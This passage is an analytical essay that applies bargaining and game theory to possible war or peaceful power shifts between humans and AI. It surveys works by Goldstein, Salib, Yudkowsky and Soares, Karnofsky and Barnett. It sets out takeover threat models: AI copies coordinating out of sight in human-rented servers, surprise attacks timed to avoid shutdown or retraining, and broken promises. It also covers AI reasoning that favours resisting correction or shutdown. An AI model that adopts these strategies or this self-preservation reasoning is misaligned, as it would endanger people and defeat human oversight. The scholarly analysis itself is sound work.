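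An AI whose strength depends mostly on secrets could have the same difficulty more severely, because showing humans its strength would weaken it. For example, the most convincing way to prove that it can shut down a power grid is to point out the flaw in the software, but engineers would then fix the flaw.

Goldstein's remedies include better tests of militarily useful abilities, war games involving AI, and research into how AI systems work internally. These would probably reduce disagreement. But Powell points out that some wars start because one side has learned the truth about the other. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Better measurement of AI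 could similarly make humans more willing to fight if it showed that AI was about to overtake them.

### When one side is getting stronger

In the next example, both sides know the odds exactly and still fight. Suppose there are two pots, one this year and one next year, each worth 1. Whoever wins a war this year gets both pots, minus the 10% that the war destroys. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 this year and will be 0.9 next year.

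If humans fight now, they get 0.8 × 2 × 0.9, or 1.44, on average. If they wait, the most the AI can give them this year is the entire pot, which is worth 1. Next year the AI could get 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, by fighting. It won't accept less than that, so humans would get at most 0.19. Waiting is worth at most 1.19 to humans, so they attack.

To avoid war, the AI could offer humans all of this year's pot and half of next year's, which would give them 1.5 and leave it with 0.5. Both sides would do better than by fighting now, which would give the AI only 0.36 on average. But next year the AI could demand at least 0.81, and nothing would hold it to its promise of taking 0.5. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them can't trust the other to keep it.

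A smaller *power shift* (change in the chance of victory) doesn't have this effect. If the AI's chance rises only to 0.4, it will settle for 0.36 next year. Humans can then get up to 1.64 by waiting, so they have no reason to attack. In this example, they have a reason to attack only if the AI's chance will rise above about 0.62.

The result also depends on how destructive the war is and how far ahead people look:

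| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed | Number of pots | Humans get by fighting now | Humans get by waiting, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.9 | 10% | 2 | 1.44 | 1.19 |
| 0.2, then 0.4 | 10% | 2 | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| 0.2, then 0.4 | 10% | 5 | 3.60 | 3.56 |
| 0.2, then 0.9 | 30% | 2 | 1.12 | 1.37 |

In the five-pot case, the AI's chance rises once, after the first year, and then stays at 0.4. This modest rise is enough to cause a war, because humans would live with the worse terms for four years instead of one. Powell shows that, in general, if both sides care enough about the distant future, the declining side fights whenever the rise in the other side's chance, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. Here 0.2 × 0.9 is 0.18, which is greater than 0.1. A president who cares about the next century might therefore attack where one who thinks only as far as the next election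 might let the AI overtake humanity.

Goldstein expects large power shifts for three reasons. AI systems have improved predictably as developers have used more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew. And AI may increasingly improve AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous because, if power shifts smoothly, rational sides may be able to keep adjusting their deal. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to find allies or build its own strength.

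However, a sudden jump in an AI's benchmark score doesn't show that its chance of winning a war has jumped too. Some benchmarks give no credit for a nearly correct answer, so steady improvement can look sudden. Steady improvement can also change the military balance suddenly. An AI's hacking skills might improve smoothly for years without affecting that balance, until they become good enough to disable the other side's missiles.

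The argument has some historical support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, one that a state fights now to avoid being weaker later. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army and railways. But Fearon thinks this worry made Germany more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war on its own. In other cases, the declining side didn't start a war. Britain let the United States overtake it peacefully, and the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during the four years when only the Americans had nuclear weapons.

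### Deals that change the balance of power

Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939, Stalin wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands that he seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns might have accepted losing the islands, but Fearon explains that they feared Stalin would use his improved position to demand more. They refused, and the Soviet Union invaded.

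Goldstein expects disputes of this kind over whether humans can switch an AI off and whether an AI may improve itself. Both matter to an AI with almost any goal, because it can't achieve much while switched off and could achieve more if it were smarter. An AI that accepts an off-switch has to trust humans not to use it whenever they want better terms. Humans who let an AI improve itself have to trust the smarter AI to keep the agreement they made with the earlier version.

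Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift power to a limited degree. That seems too pessimistic. In the examples above, where both sides cared only about the next two years, a large shift caused a war and a small one didn't. Fearon adds that strategic territory leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the military balance. Computing power can be divided into small amounts, so humans and AI could in principle agree to add a few chips at a time, as long as inspectors could count them. An off-switch is harder to divide, but humans could keep switches for some data centers and not others.

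A rising side can also give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European states that gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes let their rivals gain some too, for roughly this reason. Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities would similarly limit AI's strength. An AI that understood this might even support a cap if humans would otherwise attack while they still could.

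### Humans might attack first

In the bargaining model, humanity would have a stronger reason than AI to start a preventive war, because its relative power would be declining, although most stories about such a war begin with the AI attacking. An AI whose chance of winning is about to rise from 20% to 90% would much rather wait.

Humans might go to war with an AI even if they didn't believe it was planning to attack them. Fearon argues that a declining state fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it wouldn't have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to put pressure on the American economy.

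People fear that an AI could gain power through the corporate route, and that shift in power could cause a war even if the AI gained its wealth peacefully. If an AI lawfully owned most of the world's power stations, governments might decide to seize or bomb its data centers before it became impossible to refuse its terms, even if the AI had no wish to hurt anyone.

The AI could anticipate all this. Goldstein notes that a rising power may strike first because it expects the declining one to attack. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) argues that writers on AI risk have neglected this motive. They have worried mostly about an AI that harms us while carrying out its assigned task, but an AI might also come to see humans as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate us.

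Growing dependence on AI makes AI more powerful, which gives humans a reason to attack soon, but it also makes an attack more destructive. If hospitals, banks and food deliveries all run on AI, a war that destroys the AI also destroys much of the pot. The last row of the table shows that if losses from the war rise from 10% to 30%, humans would do better to wait, even though they know the AI will be far stronger next year. They would then accept 37% or less of the second pot without a fight. A company might therefore protect its AI from attack by first making it indispensable.

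A country that expects its rival to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) may think it has little time left to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects countries in that position to consider preventive action, including war. Such a war could start before any AI had goals of its own, and the AI systems the two sides used to fight it might end up with much of the power.

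### Why a war might have no limits

Countries at war usually limit how they fight. They may spare cities, leave nuclear weapons unused or stop at a border. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies can settle on such limits with little or no communication. They choose *focal points*, which are limits that stand out to both sides and that each expects the other to notice. A coastline works better than a line drawn halfway across a plain, because everyone can see when an army has crossed it.

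Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war with a game that theorists call a stag hunt. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the side choosing the column:

| | Total war | Limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both limit their attacks. But a side gets nothing if it limits its attacks and the other doesn't, so each wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a side should limit its attacks only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Enemies usually get that confidence from focal points.

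Goldstein argues that AI and humans would have few obvious limits on war that both sides could agree to. Governments spare the other side's civilians partly to protect their own, but an AI side may have no civilians, because any copy of an AI could join the fighting. It may have no cities for humans to spare, and its data centers may be inside human cities. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans. Even tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they treated you, requires some idea of what an equivalent response would be.

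AI would probably have more to lose than this suggests. An AI side would need power stations and chip factories, which are expensive and slow to replace, and humans could offer not to attack them. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate in a stag hunt if coordination were their only problem, since they could tell each other their plans. AI systems could also tell humans their plans, although an enemy may not believe them.

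A lack of focal points also doesn't explain why a war would start. Goldstein lists it among his causes of war, but his argument is mainly about escalation. The numbers in his table match the bargaining model for two equally strong sides if total war destroys 80% of the pot and limited war destroys 20%. If the sides expected total war, both would prefer any deal that gave one side between 10% and 90% of the pot to fighting. If they expected limited war, that range would be only 40% to 60%. So the lack of limits should make rational sides more reluctant to start a war, though it would make the war much worse if it happened anyway.

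Some of Goldstein's remedies would deliberately create focal points. Humans could give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war might at least be about a border. They could also keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that countries publish price lists for a war in advance, which in this case might match each human city to a cluster of computers. However, a territory would also give AI a base from which to fight, so it could limit the war while making a power shift larger.

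### Which AIs would be fighting

The argument so far has treated AI as a single side with one set of interests. When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on an online forum, one reader objected that the argument assumes humans and AIs would each be unified, which seemed unlikely. AI systems from different companies may have nothing in common except what they are made of. Humans are no more united, and some would be making a lot of money from the AI that others wanted to attack.

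Goldstein replied that the argument requires only that one AI, or a group acting together, gain enough power to compete with human states. The paper describes several ways this could happen. AI workers might begin by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pool their money to pay for research that benefits them all. They might set up a police force to protect AIs from hostile humans and other AIs, and eventually collect taxes to pay for it.

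He also suggests that AI corporations could grow very large. If they controlled enough resources and consistently protected AIs' interests, they might come to rival human states. So the leading argument for the military route includes the corporate route as one way for AI to become strong enough to fight.

Even without a government of their own, AIs might fight a civil war within a country, perhaps as loosely organized guerrillas. Goldstein thinks this is most likely if humans treat them as slaves, and most likely to succeed in a country with weak political institutions. A victory there could create the first AI state. To make revolt harder, he suggests giving AIs some loyalty to their countries and building them with many different designs, so that they think differently and have trouble coordinating.

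His reply shows that a war is possible without perfect unity, but not how likely AIs are to form a side at all. AIs that work for rival companies might gain more from helping humans defeat each other. Human states usually ally against particular threats, and there is no obvious reason why all the AIs would end up in one alliance and all the humans in the other.

Another reader objected that negotiating with an AI might be impossible, and had always pictured an AI disaster as more like a hurricane or an asteroid strike. Goldstein's model covers only AIs that can anticipate what others will do and plan around it. An AI that could outmaneuver a government could presumably understand an offer from one, so the comparison doesn't fit a capable AI very well. A more serious worry is that the AI would understand the offer and have no reason to accept it.

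### An attack by a much stronger AI

Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human-level power because war does less damage as the gap in power between the two sides widens. He compares the extreme case to humans stepping on anthills. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of what the two sides are fighting over. The AI will accept no less than about 98% of the total, and humans will let it have up to about 99%. A deal is still possible, but it saves the AI at most 1% of the total. If leaving humans alone means even a small chance that they later build a rival AI, the AI may prefer to go to war to remove that risk.

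An AI in this position has a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else combined. Such a lead could begin in business rather than with weapons. In his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might become powerful, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose costs became so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He described this as basically taking over the world. The company would still need some way to stop governments from taking its factories, but it would have a lot of money to spend on the problem.

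The best-known argument that AI would take over violently comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that sufficiently smart AIs would develop goals that conflict with ours, and that in a fight with superintelligence, "The contest wouldn't even be close." According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they compare this to playing against the chess program Stockfish. You can't predict its moves, but you can be confident it will beat you.

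Comparing a war to a chess game favors the AI, because both chess players start with the same pieces. A strong player could beat the chess engine Stockfish if the engine started without its queen. Humans would begin a war with nearly all the soldiers, land and factories, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether the AI's intelligence could make up for that disadvantage and on how much humans had already handed over to it.

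Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. It would only need to be about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius, because it could copy itself almost instantly and work around the clock, while humans need about twenty years to produce one adult. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the fictional scenario in their book, in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for the cures. The story is hard to assign to either route, because the AI attacks humanity in secret and then gets people to give it more power voluntarily.

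Holden Karnofsky made the argument from numbers earlier, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagined an AI that could do any work a human can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware.

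Karnofsky thought these AIs would mostly behave well until they could act together, while their numbers grew. They would need a place where humans couldn't switch them off. A human ally could rent the servers and buy the land, so the AIs' headquarters would officially be human property and the authorities would have little reason to look inside.

Karnofsky's scenario makes Goldstein's limit less clear-cut, because each AI copy has roughly human abilities but the copies together could be far stronger than any country. A forum reader who liked Goldstein's paper also doubted that "human level" covers much of the range of AI abilities. If AI passes through human level quickly, the two sides may be evenly matched enough to bargain for only a short period.

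### Why a deal might not prevent it

While humans can still shut an AI down, they could offer to let it become superintelligent in exchange for a promise to use part of the universe's resources for human benefit. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the AI would break its word. Humans evolved a sense of honor because they lived among people they would have to deal with again, and training is unlikely to produce one in an AI. Humans would also have no way to punish a superintelligent AI for breaking the promise.

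This is a harder form of the commitment problem. Even if an AI could bind itself to keep a promise, humans couldn't distinguish it from one that was lying or mistaken about what its future self would do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to a customer who can't tell working cars from broken ones, so even honest dealers lose the sale.

AIs might find it easier to cooperate with one another than with humans. Researchers at MIRI wrote a simple program, FairBot, that reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots will cooperate even if their code is completely different. If advanced AIs could inspect each other in a similar way, they might form alliances that humans couldn't join. This would weaken the objection that AIs are too divided to unite against humans.

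The argument about promises is strongest for a superintelligence that needs nothing from us. Weaker AIs may keep their deals, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept, and an AI that still depends on human workers has a practical reason to do so. They would answer that this is temporary. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that horses could still work after people found better uses for the hay, but feeding them wasn't always profitable. By contrast, AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that we fail to trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them. Ants can do many things we can't, and if they could understand an offer to spare their lives in exchange for leaving the kitchen, we would probably make it.

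### Waiting for the right moment

An AI planning a surprise attack also has a timing problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to pass up the chance. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate next time.

Suppose that an AI has a 60% chance of winning a war if it strikes first and a 30% chance if humans do, and that each side's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the resources in dispute. The AI won't accept a peace that gives it less than 50% of those resources, because it could expect that much from striking first. Humans would win 70% of the time by striking first, so they won't accept less than 60%. These demands add up to 110%, so no peaceful division is stable.

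Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often this large between states. European leaders greatly exaggerated the value of attacking first in July 1914, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages mostly make other problems harder to solve. But they might be larger for an AI. If people discover its plot early, they can shut down the servers, but if it disables their communications in the first hour, it may never face an organized response.

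If the AI can wait until it is certain to win, humans may get no warning. But waiting may be risky for the AI, because its developers might retrain it or a rival company might release a stronger system with different goals. An AI that expects to lose its chance could attack even with a 10% chance of success. Most such attacks would fail, and a failed attack would be much better evidence of the danger than any argument. People would then probably be far more willing to restrict AI. How much warning humans get may therefore depend on how much competition the AI faces.

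## The case that AI gains wealth lawfully and peace holds

An AI that can get most of what it wants by earning money has less reason to start a war it might lose. Barnett (2020), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a long-running series of short online posts, summarized this view in April 2024. He expects misaligned AIs to ask for legal rights, get jobs and buy what they want, and he thinks people could be better off as a result. (He later cofounded Mechanize, a startup that wants AI to automate work, and he favors faster AI development.)

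The usual example of a misaligned AI is one that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a person, stealing paperclips is a bad plan, because the police might catch it and switch it off. If it can have a bank account, it can do a dentist's bookkeeping and spend its wages on paperclips. The dentist gets accurate books, even though the AI doesn't care about dentistry.

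### Why an AI might not rebel

Barnett doubts that any single AI could overthrow the world's institutions, because other AIs of similar strength would exist. Wealth among people, power among countries and revenue among companies are all very unequal, but one party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. He also doesn't expect AIs to unite against humans, since even two copies of the same AI might each care mainly about itself. He expects AIs to get better at coordinating only gradually, which would give people time to react.

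One critic suggested comparing species instead, which supports the opposite conclusion because humans have far more power than all other animals combined. It isn't obvious which comparison is better, since AIs would be a new kind of agent but would develop within human institutions.

Barnett also argues that an AI that could win a war might still not want one. As in the bargaining model, by going to war the AI would waste resources and risk losing everything. If humans were weak, the AI could defeat them easily but would gain little, much as modern governments gain little by attacking hunter-gatherers. AIs would also become obsolete as newer ones arrived, so an AI that helped to rob humans would set a precedent for the next generation to rob it. In an early outline of the argument, Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

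The waste of a war may not matter much to an AI with big enough plans. If it wants to use the energy of whole stars, 50 years of rebuilding is a small delay.

Barnett takes the objection about speed most seriously. An AI that expected to lose its advantage soon, perhaps to rivals that share human goals, couldn't spend decades getting rich. And if AIs came to own 95% of the world's capital within a few years but had no vote, governments would be tempted to tax it all away. Barnett agrees that this is a problem and hopes for institutions flexible enough to adjust before anyone has a reason to overthrow them. That goal is sensible, but he doesn't explain how a legislature could achieve it within a few years.

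### Aristocrats who stayed comfortable

Humans might lose most of their relative power even if peace holds, and Barnett thinks this could be a good outcome. He compares humans to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as the economy grew, but they didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people eventually became much better off. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history to warn that owners can lose power.

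He adds that AIs may have interests that matter morally. If so, judging the outcome only by what humans lose would be like judging the industrial revolution only by its effects on dukes.

The comparison works best for countries like Britain. Russian aristocrats lost their land in the revolution of 1917, and many lost their lives. So whether a group can safely lose relative power depends a lot on whether the newly powerful keep respecting its property. The moral part of the argument is also uncertain, because no one gains what humans give up unless AIs have lives that can go well or badly.

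### A game in which both sides attack

Barnett's argument requires a legal way for AIs to earn and keep money, which they don't currently have. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that this lack makes war more likely. The previous section covers Goldstein's case for expecting war between AI and humanity.

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If it shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The company also owns all of the AI's time and anything it earns, so the AI can't pursue its own goals. The AI therefore has a reason to resist the company, and because the police and the courts would side with the company, it has a reason to disable them too.

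In the model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down and retraining it to have different goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff, and the second is the humans' payoff:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

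The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and peace could hold without any change in the law. Salib and Goldstein recognize that other games might fit, but they chose this one because it is common in models of conflict and the hardest to escape. Like Goldstein's case for war, the argument covers only AIs that might defeat humans but couldn't be sure of winning.

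Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it in this game, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, because the winner would leave no court where the loser could sue.

Another idea is to give AIs a right not to be deleted while still making them work for humans. Suppose this right moves 1,500 from humans to an AI that obeys, so the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a war that would get it 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would get them 3,000.

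But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right would work, because humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with less than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that costs them money every day.

### Many small trades

An ordinary sale can also be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a buyer and a seller each gain 3 from an honest sale. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5, and the seller gets 0. Each side has a reason to cheat, so the sale doesn't happen and each gets 1. If the victim can sue, cheating leaves each side with only 2, so both do better by being honest.

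Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts of this kind with humans. A company might give an AI some computing time to use as it likes, and the AI might design a vaccine in return. If either side cheats, the courts still exist and can order it to pay damages.

Repeated trade can be worth more than a successful attack, because an attack ends the game and prevents any further trade. If a trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

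That calculation treats a gain in ten years as worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but this holds only if the discount is small. Suppose the two sides trade once a day, and each day there is a chance *c* that trade ends permanently. The AI can then expect about 3/*c* from trading, which is more than 5,000 only if *c* is below 0.06%, or about 20% a year. An AI that thought it had a one-in-four chance of permanent shutdown each year would do better to attack immediately. Developers today retire most models within a few years, so they would have to change this practice and convince the AI that they had.

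In the 2025 interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan raised a series of objections. Salib agreed that the model is very simple, with only two players and no discounting, and hoped that game theorists would build better ones.

Trade also doesn't rule out war. If the AI expects humans to attack, it still does better by attacking, so the new game is a stag hunt like the one in the previous section. Let *V* be the total value of trading and *q* the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is better than attacking if *qV* is greater than 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). If *V* is 5,001, each side has to be about 99.9% sure that the other will trade. If *V* is 10,000, being 17% sure is enough. The argument is therefore much stronger if trade is worth far more than conquest, rather than only slightly more.

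Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AIs are dangerous. Humans could take everything a weak AI produces, so paying it would be a believable sign that they intend to cooperate, because they would be giving up money they could keep.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners, so trade does not guarantee peace.

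### Why these three rights

The proposal gives AIs the right to own property and to sue people who harm them, as well as the right to make contracts. Without property rights, contracts would be nearly worthless to an AI, because anyone could take what it had earned. If people could legally destroy an AI, they could also threaten it into accepting bad terms. Salib and Goldstein compare this with Portugal, where the Inquisition went after the richest Jewish merchants because it could extort their wealth. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there.

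Corporations already have these three rights. Salib and Goldstein base their case only on how AIs would respond to incentives, not on whether AIs are conscious, which nobody knows how to test.

They would refuse AIs some rights that people value highly. A right to self-improvement could cause a sudden shift in power. A right to reproduce would let an AI make millions of copies of itself. A right to privacy would make it harder for humans to judge their chances in a war.

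Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs. An AI without a vote might worry that a future government would tax away everything it owned. But foreigners and foreign companies can't vote in most elections, and governments rarely ruin them with taxes, because their business is valuable.

These rights would make AI much less profitable to build, since a company couldn't keep an AI on its own servers and make it work all day without pay. Filan suggested that the proposal might in practice pause AI development. Salib replied that AIs could owe their developers a share of their income, perhaps 15% or 20%, until investors had earned a large fixed return. Without such payments, companies might avoid building AIs that qualify for rights, or move to a country that doesn't grant those rights.

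### A wage too low to live on

The case for peace through trade depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans might, even if AI is better at every job, because of *comparative advantage*. Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the work herself would cost Alice $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty.

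An AI might hire people for the same reason. If it wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible, it could find more by paying a person to maintain its servers than by using its own computing power to control a repair robot.

Both sides can gain from trade, but the human's gain may be tiny. Suppose an AI can use one day of computing power either to do research worth $500 or to control robots that clean 1,000 server racks. Cleaning one rack costs it $0.50 in lost research, so it will pay someone at most $0.50 to do the job. A person can clean one rack a day and could otherwise earn only $0.10. Both are better off at any wage between $0.10 and $0.50, but if food and shelter cost $2 a day, the person still starves.

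Better AI could raise or lower this wage:

| Value of a day's research by the AI | Racks it could clean instead | Most it would pay per rack | Could the wage cover $2 a day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1,000 | $0.50 | No |
| $5,000 | 1,000 | $5.00 | Yes |
| $5,000 | 10,000 | $0.50 | No |

Salib and Goldstein are right that a more capable AI may gain more by hiring people. But in this example, wages rise only if the AI improves faster at research than at cleaning. And if there are far more people than racks, competition will push the wage down toward $0.10 either way.

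The outcome also depends on which resource AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, people are useful because they can work without them. But people compete with AI for energy, which they need to grow food and heat their homes. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They hope that a very capable AI would solve the shortage instead, perhaps by helping to build fusion reactors.

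When Filan raised the problem of wages below subsistence, Salib agreed that the theory doesn't rule them out. Salib also agreed that explaining a job to a person might take an AI more effort than the work was worth. Salib replied that we should find out which of these outcomes are likely, which is reasonable but leaves the problem open.

Barnett argues instead that people don't have to live on wages. Retired people live comfortably on savings, investments and government benefits, and humans will start out owning almost everything. If AIs are better investors, people might own a shrinking share of the world's wealth but could still grow richer. This is a good reply for people who own a lot of shares, but most people don't, and they would need governments to tax the owners, human or AI, on their behalf.

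### When robbing humans is cheap

Living off property is safe only while something stops others from taking it. If human labor is worth very little, an AI that kills or robs people loses very little trade. The bargaining model then implies that the most humans could get in a negotiation is roughly what the AI would lose in wiping them out.

A peace deal could leave people with far less than they need. Farming alone uses about 44% of the world's habitable land. If the AI would lose the equivalent of 1% of the world's resources in a war, the two sides might still reach a deal, but most people would go hungry under it.

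Salib and Goldstein respond that only an extraordinarily powerful AI could ignore the losses it would suffer in a war. It would have to be almost certain of winning before humans could destroy much of what it wanted. Humans could also increase those losses. An off-switch that worked only half the time would still be a serious deterrent. So would a system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips after an attack, because people could manage without those chips better than an AI could. But Salib and Goldstein accept that if an AI were powerful enough to avoid all of these losses, its legal rights would make no difference.

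Salib gave Filan the example of Guatemala, whose natural resources the United States could seize without much military difficulty, though it prefers to buy the country's coffee. But in 1954 the CIA organized a coup against Guatemala's elected government, which had taken land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm that had lobbied Washington for help. Guatemala survived and kept trading, but it couldn't choose its own land policy.

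Filan also asked what would happen if everyone could see that AIs would eventually have no use for humans, which would give both sides a reason to attack early. Salib thought people should be "medium worried" about this. In the model, peace depends on both sides believing that trade could continue indefinitely, so it might hold better if nobody knew when human labor would lose its value. Salib mainly suggested using the peaceful years to agree on rules that slow AI's improvement.

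### Peaceful doesn't mean voluntary

People could also suffer a catastrophe without any war or theft. One reply to Barnett describes a hypothetical case in which AIs invent an ideology as contagious as communism and Christianity combined. Its followers worship the AIs and willingly starve so that the robot economy can have their resources.

In the critic's other example, AIs bribe politicians to legalize heat pollution and then cover the ocean floor with factories that build more factories. The oceans boil, and almost everyone dies. Barnett answered that he would call this violent and unlawful, since bribery is a crime and people would presumably try to stop the factories. The critic replied that the AIs could lobby legally instead, and that we don't call coal companies violent when their pollution melts ice caps and causes floods.

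The critic acknowledged that these examples are extreme, but the point about coal is a good one. Laws determine which harms are allowed, so anyone with enough influence over them can legally do a great deal of damage. On the ideology example, Barnett replied that honest persuasion is hard to tell apart from propaganda in speculative scenarios, so he prefers to concentrate on violent takeover. That narrows what his argument covers, since he could be right about war and people could still end up badly off.

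Another critic doubts that law would restrain AIs as well as it restrains people. Most people never seriously consider robbing their neighbors, so a fairly honest police force has to deal with only the small minority who do. If nearly every AI looked for profitable crimes, including the AIs that worked for the police, enforcement would be much harder. Barnett thinks people are honest largely because societies have learned to make dishonesty unprofitable, and that the same methods could work on AIs. Companies are a partial precedent, since they pursue profit fairly ruthlessly and mostly obey the law, but they have human employees who can refuse to break it.

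### Peace could make AI rich

Salib and Goldstein recognize that an AI allowed to own property might use its savings to become too strong for humans to resist. They answer that war is practically certain in their model if AIs have no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it.

That answer depends on war being so likely without rights. Suppose rights reduce the chance of war to 30%, but humans would lose any war that did occur because the AI has had time to grow rich. If war is certain without rights and humans would lose half the time, rights reduce the risk of defeat from 50% to 30%. But if war without rights is only 40% likely, with the same odds of losing, rights increase the risk from 20% to 30%.

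To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would give AIs duties along with the rights. AIs couldn't buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they could improve themselves only with human oversight. They might also have to tell regulators how they used their computing power. An AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for small offenses and bar it from certain markets for larger ones. The penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape human control, even if the violation hadn't hurt anyone yet.

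The ban on political influence may be the hardest to enforce, because an AI's trading partners can vote. If an AI pays most of the wages in a town, the people there will probably oppose any law that would drive it away, so the AI can influence politics without donating to anyone's campaign.

Harari wants to deny AIs legal personhood because he fears this kind of power. Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs the parts of personhood that make trade possible, which a law could do directly or through company shells such as the proposed A-corps. If AIs are denied personhood, a misaligned AI has no lawful way to pursue its goals and little to lose by rebelling. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would give it a reason to keep the peace, but would also let it gain power by the corporate route. The more valuable its trade with humans becomes, the less either side will want a war, and the more humans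 would lose by taking those rights back.

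## Whether corporate political influence has grown over the long run

Corporations are the closest precedent for a nonhuman legal person that takes part in politics. If they have been gaining political influence for more than a century, as many people assume, AI systems working through them might inherit that influence and add to it. The case for the corporate route doesn't depend on such a trend, but the trend would make that route look more likely.

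Corporate political influence could mean corporations' legal rights, their political spending, their economic size or their actual effect on policy. In the United States, where records are unusually good, the first three have followed different trends. The largest companies own a much bigger share of corporate assets than they did in the 1930s. Corporations' political rights have shrunk and then grown again, while lobbying spending is about the same share of the economy as in the late 1990s. The effect on policy matters most, but nobody has a good long-run measure of it.

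### Legal rights since 1886

In the 1880s, California officials included the fences beside its tracks when they taxed the Southern Pacific Railroad. The railroad objected, partly because the state taxed it more harshly than people. The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War mainly to protect people freed from slavery, guarantees every "person" the equal protection of the laws.

In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Supreme Court sided with the railroad on a narrow point about the taxation of its fences. Before the hearing, Chief Justice Morrison Waite had announced that all the justices thought the Fourteenth Amendment covered corporations. The court reporter included this remark in the published summary, and later courts treated it as settled law.

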